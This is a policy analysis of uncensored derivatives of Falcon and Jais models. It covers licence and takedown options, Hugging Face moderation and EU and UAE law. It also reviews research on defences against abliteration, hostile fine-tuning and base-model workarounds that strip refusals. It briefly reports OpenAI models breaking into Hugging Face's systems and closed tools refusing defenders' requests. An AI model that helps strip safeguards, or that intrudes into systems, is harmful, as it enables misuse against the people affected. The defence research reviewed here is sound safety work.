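People who reused huihui-ai's models did not all apply the same licence label. Triangle104 kept TII's licence label on a compressed copy of the 10B version. darkc0de trained the same version further and labelled the result Apache 2.0. darkc0de's model card credits huihui-ai's model as the starting point and describes both rounds of additional training, but it doesn't mention TII's licence or policy.

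TII lets makers choose their own terms for a derivative, so darkc0de could use the Apache label, but darkc0de left out the policy that has to come with those terms. This may well have been an innocent mistake, since TII bases its licence on Apache 2.0, and Apache 2.0 was the correct label for the first Falcon models. Still, a person who finds only darkc0de's page has no reason to think that TII restricts what they may do with the model.

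## Could anyone have an uncensored version taken down?

Hugging Face could remove any uncensored Falcon from its own site, as it has done with other models. TII and Inception would find it harder to have one taken down because their licences let people remove refusals. They would have to object to something else, such as a missing notice, and it is doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in a model's weights. Governments can punish people who use a model to commit crimes, but European and UAE law provide few ways to act against the model itself.

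### Does copyright protect a model's weights?

A licence like TII's gives people permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright does not cover the weights, people don't need that permission and may be able to ignore the licence's conditions.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American copyright law probably does not protect weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office expects that person to have exercised "creative control" over the work. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning an input into an output.

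One objection to this argument is that the files a computer runs as ordinary software are also long strings of machine-produced numbers, and courts protect those. Henderson and Lemley reply that such files translate code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes a model's weights in any form. This reply is persuasive for a base model trained on a huge scrape of the web. It is slightly less persuasive for the safety training in Jais, because the developers wrote or selected the training examples to get a particular result, but even there the training process determined the numbers.

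A developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data or in the software that runs the model. Henderson and Lemley doubt the training data claim, because developers mostly gather whatever they can scrape and the United States has no separate right in databases. The software claim is stronger but less useful, because people can run the same weights with other software. For example, the first Jais models came with their own code, but llama.cpp can now run them without it.

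All of this concerns American law, and Henderson and Lemley present it as their reading of an unsettled question. They cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about Canada and the EU. TII's licence for its weights doesn't specify which country's law applies, so a dispute could reach a court that takes a different view.

### Would a takedown notice work anyway?

A developer may be able to get a model removed without winning a lawsuit. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law, lets a copyright owner send a takedown notice to the website hosting the material. The website usually complies because doing so protects it from liability. If the uploader contests the notice, the website can restore the material unless the complainant goes to court.

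An uploader who contests a notice has to give a name and address, which may deter someone who publishes under a pseudonym. TII could therefore get a model removed with a weak claim because the uploader chose not to contest it.

Meta sent takedown notices in March 2023, when copies of its first Llama model were spreading online. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began contesting the notices. Meta had a stronger complaint than TII would have, because it had offered that model only to approved researchers, while TII has given everyone permission to share Falcon.

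TII would also have to identify a condition that the uploader broke. The strongest complaint would be about darkc0de's fine-tune of the abliterated Falcon 3 10B, which does not include TII's acceptable use policy. American courts have enforced conditions like this in open-source software licences, though in cases where copyright clearly covered the software. TII would have weaker complaints about huihui-ai's and Hartford's models, where it could point to at most a missing attribution sentence and a possibly wrong licence file.

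These faults are easy to fix. darkc0de could add TII's policy to the page in a few minutes and probably put the model back up, and it still wouldn't refuse requests.

The same American law also restricts tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but Henderson and Lemley don't think a model's refusals count as a lock. They report that the Copyright Office agrees, and does not consider bypassing a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning a model to avoid them, to be circumvention under this law. It would be odd to treat abliteration differently, since the person doing it already has the complete weights.

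### Could TII rely on a contract?

A contract can be binding even if nobody owns a copyright. If someone accepts TII's terms before downloading Falcon 3, TII can argue that they promised to follow its policy. Henderson and Lemley explain that American courts usually enforce a website's terms if the site shows them clearly enough.

A contract binds only the people who make it, and someone who downloads a compressed copy from another user's page may never have dealt with TII. People often re-upload open models with the terms changed or missing, and the next user can download them without agreeing to anything.

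TII tries to deal with this by requiring everyone who shares the model to make TII's policy an enforceable term for the recipient. But if huihui-ai sets that term, huihui-ai may have the clearest right to enforce it, and it has little reason to. TII could argue that its licence grants rights directly to every recipient, but that argument is much stronger if TII has a copyright to license.

American courts also disagree about whether a contract can restrict copying that copyright law allows. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York ruled against Genius, a lyrics site that had tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics whose copyright Genius did not own. Another appeals court had taken nearly the opposite approach in 1996, holding that ordinary two-party contracts can restrict such copying without conflicting with copyright law. Many courts still follow that ruling.

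Henderson and Lemley expect rules about responsible use to survive such challenges more often than rules against competition, because a ban on harassment concerns behaviour rather than copying. TII's prohibitions are rules about responsible use, so they may be fairly enforceable against a person who accepted them and then, for example, used Falcon 3 to harass someone. But they are little help in getting an uncensored model taken down, because they don't prohibit removing a model's refusals.

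As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a model's responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. They suggest one reason is that AI developers train on text scraped from websites, sometimes against those websites' terms, and a developer that persuades a court to enforce such terms may weaken its own defence. TII trained Falcon largely on web text, so it would face the same risk.

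### How often do licence terms get lost?

A restriction is also harder to enforce if a model's users have never heard of it. As a model is copied and altered, its licence terms can be lost or replaced, which researchers call "licence drift".

The most relevant figures for uncensored derivatives come from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which compares the licence labels of original models on Hugging Face with those of their fine-tuned versions. The label changed in 14.98% of 320,065 such pairs, mostly to a less restrictive licence. For example, people who replaced Google's Gemma licence, which has rules on use, most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have none.

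darkc0de made the same kind of change to Falcon 3. Since about 85% of the fine-tuned versions kept the original label, this was the less common choice. A new label is not always a breach, either, since licences like TII's allow one.

Licence terms seem to disappear much more often when developers build applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 9,112 models with more than 20 likes from records of 1.6 million. They searched GitHub for Python code that named these models, then used a program to check that the code loaded them and didn't just mention them in a comment. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They compared each project's licence with those of the models it used.

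By their rules, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. In most of these cases, the model had a licence written for AI, often with limits on use, and the project had a permissive licence without them. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence kept that kind of licence.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues got 3.2% when they applied the EU's compatibility rules to the same links, and 1.1% with the rules from an earlier study. They argue that these older rules were designed for ordinary software and don't cover restrictions that AI licences require people to pass on.

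That criticism is fair, but their rules probably make the problem look bigger than it is for a model like Falcon. Many of the projects presumably contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when run. The developer isn't distributing the weights, and under TII's licence for Falcon 2, works that "merely link" to the model are not derivative works. A developer could therefore release such code under the MIT licence without breaking TII's terms. Users would still have to follow TII's policy, but the project's licence wouldn't mention it.

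People also break terms that are still in place. Lin and colleagues traced a set of web services to uncensored models, and concluded that these services violated the licences of at least 25.5% of the open models behind them.

Jais and the first Falcon models are under Apache 2.0, so the only licence terms an uncensored version could break are those requiring it to include the licence text and notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with Apache 2.0 or one of two similar licences. Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications that used a model with both, 5.75% kept the model's notice.

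They argue that people who reuse a model without these documents may fall outside the licence and have no permission. In theory, this would give Inception a reason, though a weak one, to demand the removal of an uncensored Jais whose maker left out the licence. The demand would depend on copyright covering the weights, and the maker could fix the problem by uploading one file. Almost everyone also leaves out these documents. Even among the major organisations in the sample, only 1.5% of models and datasets had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

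### What will Hugging Face remove?

Hugging Face can remove a model without a copyright claim because it decides what it hosts. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks websites' terms. It bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. It also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face can also moderate, case by case, material that doesn't clearly fall into a banned category.

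Lin and colleagues say that uploading uncensored models violates this policy and that Hugging Face steps in only after users report a model. If such uploads do violate the policy, Hugging Face seldom enforces it, since thousands of these models are on the site.

The duty to reduce risk beforehand is perhaps the best basis for a complaint about an uncensored Falcon. Editing the refusals out of Falcon 3 removes a safeguard, and huihui-ai's card for the 7B version has no warning. But the same complaint would apply to ordinary base models, including TII's own, which were never trained to refuse. Hugging Face would have to explain why it was removing the uncensored version while still hosting those base models.

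In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face says it looks at the tensions in each case and discusses them with staff and users. It also has milder measures than removal, such as a "not for all audiences" tag that shows a warning pop-up when someone opens the model's page. Visitors can click "View Content" to continue, or turn off the pop-ups in their settings. The tag doesn't prevent downloads, and most uncensored models don't have it.

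The best-known removal was in June 2022, when Hugging Face restricted and then disabled access to GPT-4chan. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained the model on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a message board notorious for racist abuse, and had used it to post there. Hugging Face therefore had evidence that the training data was hateful and that the model had been used on unsuspecting people. There is no comparable evidence about any of the Falcon derivatives, so the case is a weak precedent for removing them.

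Hugging Face has also removed models in at least one politically sensitive case. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reports that the company took down models that imitated Xi Jinping's voice but left up models of Joe Biden's. A Gulf government might hope for a similar removal if a derivative of Falcon or Jais insulted its leaders, but one case isn't enough to predict how Hugging Face would respond.

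Anyone can report a model on Hugging Face, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a government regulator, links to the reporting page in its guide to the site. The regulator notes that Hugging Face says it removes models that breach its policies, but that users have reportedly uploaded models capable of producing harmful material.

More recent evidence suggests that Hugging Face does little to enforce its rules. It bans intimate images made without the subject's consent, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. Of the requests its investigators monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Both the rule and the harm are clearer for these image tools than for a text model that answers more questions. If Hugging Face has let these tools operate, it is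 unlikely to search for an altered Falcon with a few dozen downloads a month.

Models removed from one site can also end up on another. After changing its policy, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that some reappeared on Hugging Face.

Copies of uncensored text models already exist in several places. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of those they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. 10a Labs counted an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original. Other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, or about nine each. Ollama would have to decide separately whether to remove the Falcon versions it hosts.

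### What could EU and UAE law reach?

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, and someone who alters a model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission set out a test for this in guidelines published in July 2025. If C is the amount of computation used to train the original model and M is the amount used to modify it, the person who modified it generally becomes a provider when

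M > C / 3

If they cannot find out or estimate C, they use a fixed figure instead. For most models this figure is 10²³ operations, which makes the threshold about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

Makers of uncensored models use far less than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Even Inception's adaptation of Llama 2 70B would probably fall below a third. Training computation is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Inception used 371 billion to adapt the 70B version, so the adaptation took about 19% as much computation. Fine-tuning on example conversations takes a tiny fraction of that, and abliteration even less.

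Even as a provider, the maker would not have to restore refusals. The basic duties are to document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold.

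Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties. Jais 2 should qualify because it is released under Apache 2.0. Falcon 3 is a harder case because TII restricts how people use it. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, but they appear to leave room for proportionate safety restrictions, and TII could argue that its short policy imposes only those. Whether Falcon 3 qualifies affects how much paperwork TII has to do, but it doesn't create a new way to have a derivative taken down.

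Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires websites that host content to let people report illegal material. An uncensored model is not illegal merely because it doesn't refuse requests, so a complainant would need to show that something else about it broke the law.

The UAE's main cybercrime law, Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021, punishes hacking, online fraud and the spreading of false information. One article covers anyone who creates or modifies an "electronic robot" to spread false news in the country. Because the offence depends on purpose, it might apply to a person who uncensored Falcon to spread false news, but probably not to someone who published an uncensored version for general use. The authorities can also block websites within the UAE, but the model would remain online elsewhere.

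Prosecutors and regulators have a better chance against people who run harmful services. Henderson and Lemley cite a lawsuit that the San Francisco City Attorney filed in August 2024 against the owners of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. They argue that laws against particular harmful uses are a better remedy than developers' private terms. In a case like this, a court can close a service without deciding who owns the weights or having every copy of the model deleted. The authorities would need evidence that someone had used an uncensored Falcon to harm people before they could bring such a case over it.

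## Can a developer publish weights that keep their refusals?

No published method reliably keeps refusals in weights that anyone can alter. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people can undo an open model's refusal training cheaply. Some defences make this harder, and one makes an uncensored copy less dangerous but doesn't protect its refusals.

### Making refusals harder to edit out

Chat models tend to refuse in short, formulaic sentences. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia suspected that abliteration works so well because such refusals leave a compact trace inside the model that is easy to find and suppress (*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, 2025).

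Their defence changes how the model refuses. They had GPT-4o write long refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines and explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples. Then they abliterated the original and retrained models and asked each one 550 harmful questions.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

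| Model | Refusals before edit | Refusals after edit | MMLU before edit | MMLU after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, defended | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, defended | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, original | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, defended | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

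The defence lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points, which most developers would probably accept. It also made abliteration more damaging. Two of the three defended models lost about five points when the researchers abliterated them, so anyone who managed to remove a few refusals would also get a worse model.

Some of the remaining "refusals" may be gibberish, because another language model judged whether each response was safe, and gibberish usually is. About 11% of the responses from the edited, defended Llama were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all of those as refusals, the true refusal rate would still be around 82%, roughly four times the undefended model's.

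None of the three models comes from the Gulf. The closest is Llama 2 7B, because Inception built its adapted 7B Jais on Llama 2. But Inception trained the adapted model much further, so the result may not apply to it.

A larger comparison shows how often a defence only appears to work. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested seven defences, including one of their own, on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The researchers work at the bank JPMorgan Chase. They scored each defended model as

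score = (1 − H) × min(C, D, 1 − R) × min(1, M / M₀)

H is the average harmfulness of the model's answers under five attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the share of responses that are coherent, D is the share that address the question, and R is how often the model refuses harmless requests. M and M₀ are its MMLU scores with and without the defence. Because the formula takes the lowest of the three middle terms, a model that avoids harm by producing gibberish gets a low score.

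The undefended models averaged 0.469. The team's own defence, also called INSEP, averaged 0.799, and the best of the six other defences averaged 0.563. Each of those six scored worse than no defence on at least one model. One made Llama 3.2 1B almost harmless, but the model also refused 86% of harmless requests.

Brugere and colleagues tested the INSEP defence against tools including Heretic, which ChiKoi7 used on Falcon 3 3B. On Qwen2.5 7B, Heretic produced a harm score of 0.85 without a defence and 0.17 with INSEP. INSEP left the model's MMLU score practically unchanged.

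These results are promising, but the team that designed INSEP also designed the test. The attacks mostly used prompts that overlapped with INSEP's training material, and the team did not test an attacker who adapts to the defended model. It has not released the defended models, so outsiders cannot attack the same weights. The team also did not compare INSEP with the KAUST method, so it is unclear which is better.

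A defence of this kind could have affected all five abliterated versions of Falcon 3. TII could not have used the KAUST method, because it released Falcon 3 about five months before the paper appeared. TII could publish a defended version now, but people would still have the old weights.

### Resisting further training

Neither team tested whether its refusals survive fine-tuning, which can also remove them. Other researchers have designed safety training to withstand it, often by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training.

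These methods have done worse in independent tests than in their developers' own. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best result is resistance to several hundred steps.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families against nine kinds of alteration, eight of them forms of fine-tuning. For each combination, they searched for the most harmful version of the model that had lost at most a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They rated harm from 0 to 1, based on how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74.

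Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B's chat model with defences already built in. The most effective defence, TAR, reduced the worst harm score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would accept that loss of ability for such a small reduction in harm.

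The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-weight models. Four left average harm within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and hostile training still brought average harm to at least 0.70.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, a short run of training on mostly harmless data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one called Booster for this situation, it reduced the harm score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Booster may therefore help when someone adapts a model carelessly, since the same study found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can also weaken refusals. But someone who wants to remove the refusals can train the model more aggressively than in this test.

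The study isn't completely independent, because one of its authors, Stephen Casper, helped to develop LAT, another of the defences tested. But it reports that LAT largely failed too.

The study includes no Falcon or Jais model. Falcon 3 shares Llama's basic design, so there is no obvious reason to expect better results from it. Results for Falcon-H1 are harder to predict because it has a hybrid design.

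Among the known Falcon derivatives, this kind of defence is most relevant to darkc0de's fine-tune. But darkc0de started from an abliterated copy, so TII would have needed a defence that survived both abliteration and fine-tuning, and neither study tested that combination.

### Why protecting the chat model is not enough

Hartford built his uncensored Falcons on TII's base models, so a stronger defence in Falcon-40B-Instruct would have made no difference to him.

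The base model is therefore an easy way around any defence that exists only in the chat model. Using it takes more work than abliteration, since someone has to train it to hold a conversation, but the result can be just as harmful. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the worst harm score after hostile training was 0.89 for the base version of Qwen3 4B and 0.85 for the chat version. For Llama 3, the chat versions were usually slightly more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers.

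A developer could try to build resistance into the base model before publishing it. Hossain and colleagues also tried their seven defences on the base version of Llama 3 8B, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

A developer can also keep the base model private. Inception had published only chat versions of Jais 2 by March 2026, so a defence in those models would have been harder to avoid. TII publishes base versions of Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1, so a defence in its chat models would stop people who edit refusals out but not people who start from the base model, as Hartford did.

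### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering does protect a base model, but it does so by limiting what the model knows rather than by preserving refusals. The developer removes text on a dangerous subject before training begins, so the model never learns it. An uncensored copy might agree to help with a biological weapon but provide little useful information.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might relate to biological threats. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In another, they used a small classifier to identify and keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering needed less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

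The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions. On a stricter version that hid the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

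They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

That is the strongest result for any of these defences, but a well-funded group could train on more tokens. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Inception used about 130 times as many as the attack, 39 billion, to adapt Llama 2 7B to Arabic. A group with similar resources would still have to find enough text on the subject, which may be the harder part.

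The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them the relevant passage, which a user could do with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage gains little from the model. That is fair for a simple fact, but less so if the user needs help understanding a difficult paper. A second defence, which disrupts the model's handling of dangerous topics, blocked this route, but none of their models withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

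Filtering is the only one of these defences that could have affected every known Falcon derivative, including Hartford's. The effect on the smaller ones would probably have been slight. Falcon 3 3B does little better than guessing on graduate-level science, so it has little expert knowledge for filtering to remove. A model the size of Falcon 180B or Jais 2 70B probably has more.

The bigger limitation is that many harmful uses need no special knowledge. A model that can write friendly emails can also write threats, and propaganda draws on the same history and politics as a school essay. Most of the services that Lin and colleagues traced to uncensored models offered sexual role-play, which a filter for weapons research would not affect. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because much of it is also used in ordinary programming.

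O'Brien and colleagues mention experiments in which other teams filtered toxic text out of the training data for models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Such filtering might make a model worse at writing abuse, but developers also have a reason to keep toxic text. The Jais Team, for example, used offensive Arabic text to teach Jais 2 to recognise it.

Training data is harder to filter when it includes Arabic as well as English. The Jais Team trained Jais 2 on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic, along with 1.6 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. An English keyword list would miss Arabic documents on the same subject, so the team would need a filter that worked in both languages. Filtering also has to come before the first training run, so Inception could not have used it to keep dangerous knowledge out of the adapted Jais models, which started with whatever Llama 2 had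 learned from Meta's data.

### What TII and Inception report

The safety sections of the latest Jais and Falcon reports describe none of these defences. In *Jais 2*, safety depends on training examples and a recommended prompt that users can leave out.

That prompt tells Jais 2 to be "brief, polite, and offer a safe alternative" when it refuses, whereas the method the KAUST researchers recommend relies on long explanations. Users may well prefer short refusals, and Abu Shairah and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could be longer than necessary. Much of Jais 2's training on regional politics does teach it to give careful, detailed answers, which might make that behaviour harder to remove, but no published test has checked this.

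Chaabane and colleagues tested the safety of Falcon-H1R, as TII released it, on 81,970 prompts. An automated classifier judged 98.19% of its final answers safe. The lowest score was 90%, on a set of 50 prompts designed to trick the model.

A high score on the released model doesn't predict how it will behave after someone alters it, as the KAUST experiment showed with the undefended Llama 2 7B. Neither the safety appendix for Falcon-H1R nor the safety section of *Jais 2* includes a comparable test.

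Neither account settles whether the developers filtered dangerous subjects out of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading AI companies mention such filtering but do not say precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

Like TII and Inception, many developers test only the released model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that most reports on leading open models include no tests of altered versions. It identified only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

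## What follows for Gulf decisions on releasing weights?

Gulf developers publish weights partly to build a reputation and attract users. When TII dropped the royalty on Falcon 40B in 2023, it said the decision would strengthen the UAE's position as a global AI leader and help a community of developers grow around its models. TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, gave similar reasons in early 2026, calling openness "central to building AI that delivers national and global value" in Computer Weekly's *UAE’s TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*.

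Arabic is another reason to release weights. In MBZUAI's (2025) announcement of Jais 2, Professor Preslav Nakov says AI development has long underserved Arabic because there is too little good training data. There is also some regional rivalry. Saudi Arabia has Humain's ALLaM and Qatar has Fanar, and TII (2026) reports that its 7B Falcon-H1 Arabic model beats both on a public leaderboard.

Officials also talk about independence from foreign suppliers. MBZUAI (2026) announced the reasoning model K2 Think V2 with G42 and Cerebras, and described it as a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". In July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-led group that promotes open models for cyber security. The National (2026) reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, called the most advanced open models essential alongside closed ones, with "sovereign control" designed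 in from the start.

That September, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models made the Gulf's most ambitious open release. K2 Horizon is a set of six models, ranging from 0.9 to 375 billion weights, released under Apache 2.0 (MBZUAI, 2026). The institute's founder, Eric Xing, says he also wants to show policymakers that a model can be both open and competitive (The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026).

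Not all of these goals require published weights. If the UAE trains its own models, it has that capability whether or not anyone else can download them, and TII could serve Arabic speakers through an app. Reputation and adoption depend more on publishing, because outsiders can then test the models and build on them. Other countries' independence also depends on publishing, because a ministry in Jordan, for example, could run Falcon on its own machines without needing anyone in Abu Dhabi to keep a service online.

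### How much risk do Gulf models add?

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. If the expected harm is H₀ without the release and H₁ with it, then

marginal risk = H₁ − H₀

Releasing a model that could help a fraudster may add almost no risk if the fraudster can already download one that is just as good.

Some safety rules are already based on this reasoning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published an example safety framework for developers (METR, 2025). The framework exempts a model from certain protections against weight theft if a more capable open model is already available. A thief would presumably gain little from stealing the weaker model.

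There is a good case that Falcon and Jais add little risk in English. By TII's own figures, its newest small reasoning model, Falcon-H1R 7B, performs about as well as larger open models. TII (2026) reports that it scored 88.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 86.2% for a 15B model from ServiceNow. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gap is about half a problem. In coding and software-agent tests, TII reports 34% for its model and 33.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. huihui-ai has already published an uncensored version of a Qwen3 model of nearly that size.

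People who want an uncensored model also have many others to choose from. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai commissioned Eric Hartford, who created the Dolphin models, to make one from a 24B Mistral model. Venice reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. The company sells access to it and to other uncensored models, including an altered version of GLM 4.7 Flash, a Chinese model. People who want such a model can therefore rent one without downloading anything, and have little reason to choose Falcon.

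The case that Gulf models do add something is strongest in Arabic. TII reports that Falcon-H1 Arabic 34B scored 75.36% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which are about twice its size. Jais 2 70B also wrote better Arabic than Qwen2.5 72B in Inception's tests. In October 2026, TII launched Falcon-Emirati, a 7B model for the Emirati dialect. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* reports that the model scored 84.83% on a test of everyday language, idioms, heritage and poetry, higher than every open model TII compared it with.

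A scammer pretending to be an Emirati bank clerk or relative could plausibly benefit from such a model, because clumsy dialect gives many scams away. But these scores measure knowledge and fluency, and nobody appears to have tested whether Gulf models write more convincing scams or propaganda than uncensored Qwen models. The two large models TII chose for comparison were also more than a year old when Falcon-H1 Arabic came out, so the Gulf lead over current models may be smaller.

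**The risk from releasing a model also differs from the risk that removing its refusals adds.** According to the Jais Team, the unaltered Falcon-H1 34B already gave unsafe answers to about half of the Arabic questions about malicious use. If that is roughly right, an Arabic-speaking criminal could get much of the model's help from TII's own version, so an uncensored copy would add less risk.

The Gulf might also add something in small models, which get less attention than Arabic. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models and copies it counted had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits home computers. TII and MBZUAI both claim to have the world's best model with 7 billion weights, which falls within the range hobbyists like to alter. If either claim is right, an uncensored version could be an improvement for someone with only a laptop. It would matter less to someone running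 a commercial service, who can rent bigger machines. The low download counts for the altered Falcon 3 models suggest that demand has been weak so far.

K2 Horizon is a harder case than any Falcon or Jais model. On the card for *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the Institute of Foundation Models reports that its largest model matches or beats open models up to 2.6 times its size (nearly a trillion weights) on tests of software tools and long tasks. Even if the claim is true, the added risk could be small, because those rival models are already available. But misjudging a model this capable could do much more harm than misjudging a 7B Falcon.

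### The argument over open models

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide a gradual increase in total risk. Suppose ten developers, one after another, each publish a model slightly more capable than the last. Each can truthfully claim to have added very little, but together they are responsible for the whole increase. This matters little for a release well behind the best open models, such as a 7B Falcon, but more for a developer that aims to compete with the best, as MBZUAI does.

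People who favour open release argue that defenders need these models too. Their best recent example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Nvidia's account in The National, closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's investigation because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it has an interest in the argument. But the example shows that refusals can stop people who have good reasons for asking about an attack.

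Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further and claims that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos works at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its safety framework. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot keep up with a ransomware gang that can change its tactics in a week. He thinks developers should not openly release dangerous capabilities at all.

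Neither side's argument is very strong for a small Falcon model, because serious attackers and defenders would both choose a more capable one. Both arguments apply to K2 Horizon. Papadatos's argument seems better for abilities that mainly help attackers and can do great damage before anyone reacts, such as help with biological weapons. Delangue's is better for ordinary security work, where defenders need to read malicious code every day.

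### What G42 and TII have promised

G42 and TII both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists both as signatories. The 16 original signatories agreed to publish policies on severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. MBZUAI, which developed K2 Horizon, was not one of them.

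G42 has published its frontier AI safety policy. TII had not published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which grouped it with Mistral and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM. TII's acceptable use policy is no substitute, because it sets rules for users and doesn't define when a model is too dangerous for TII to release.

G42's framework covers dangerous abilities related to biological threats and cyber attacks. The biological threshold includes enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, according to the extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). G42 has four levels of security for a model's weights and four levels of safeguards for its use, and it applies higher levels as the model becomes more dangerous.

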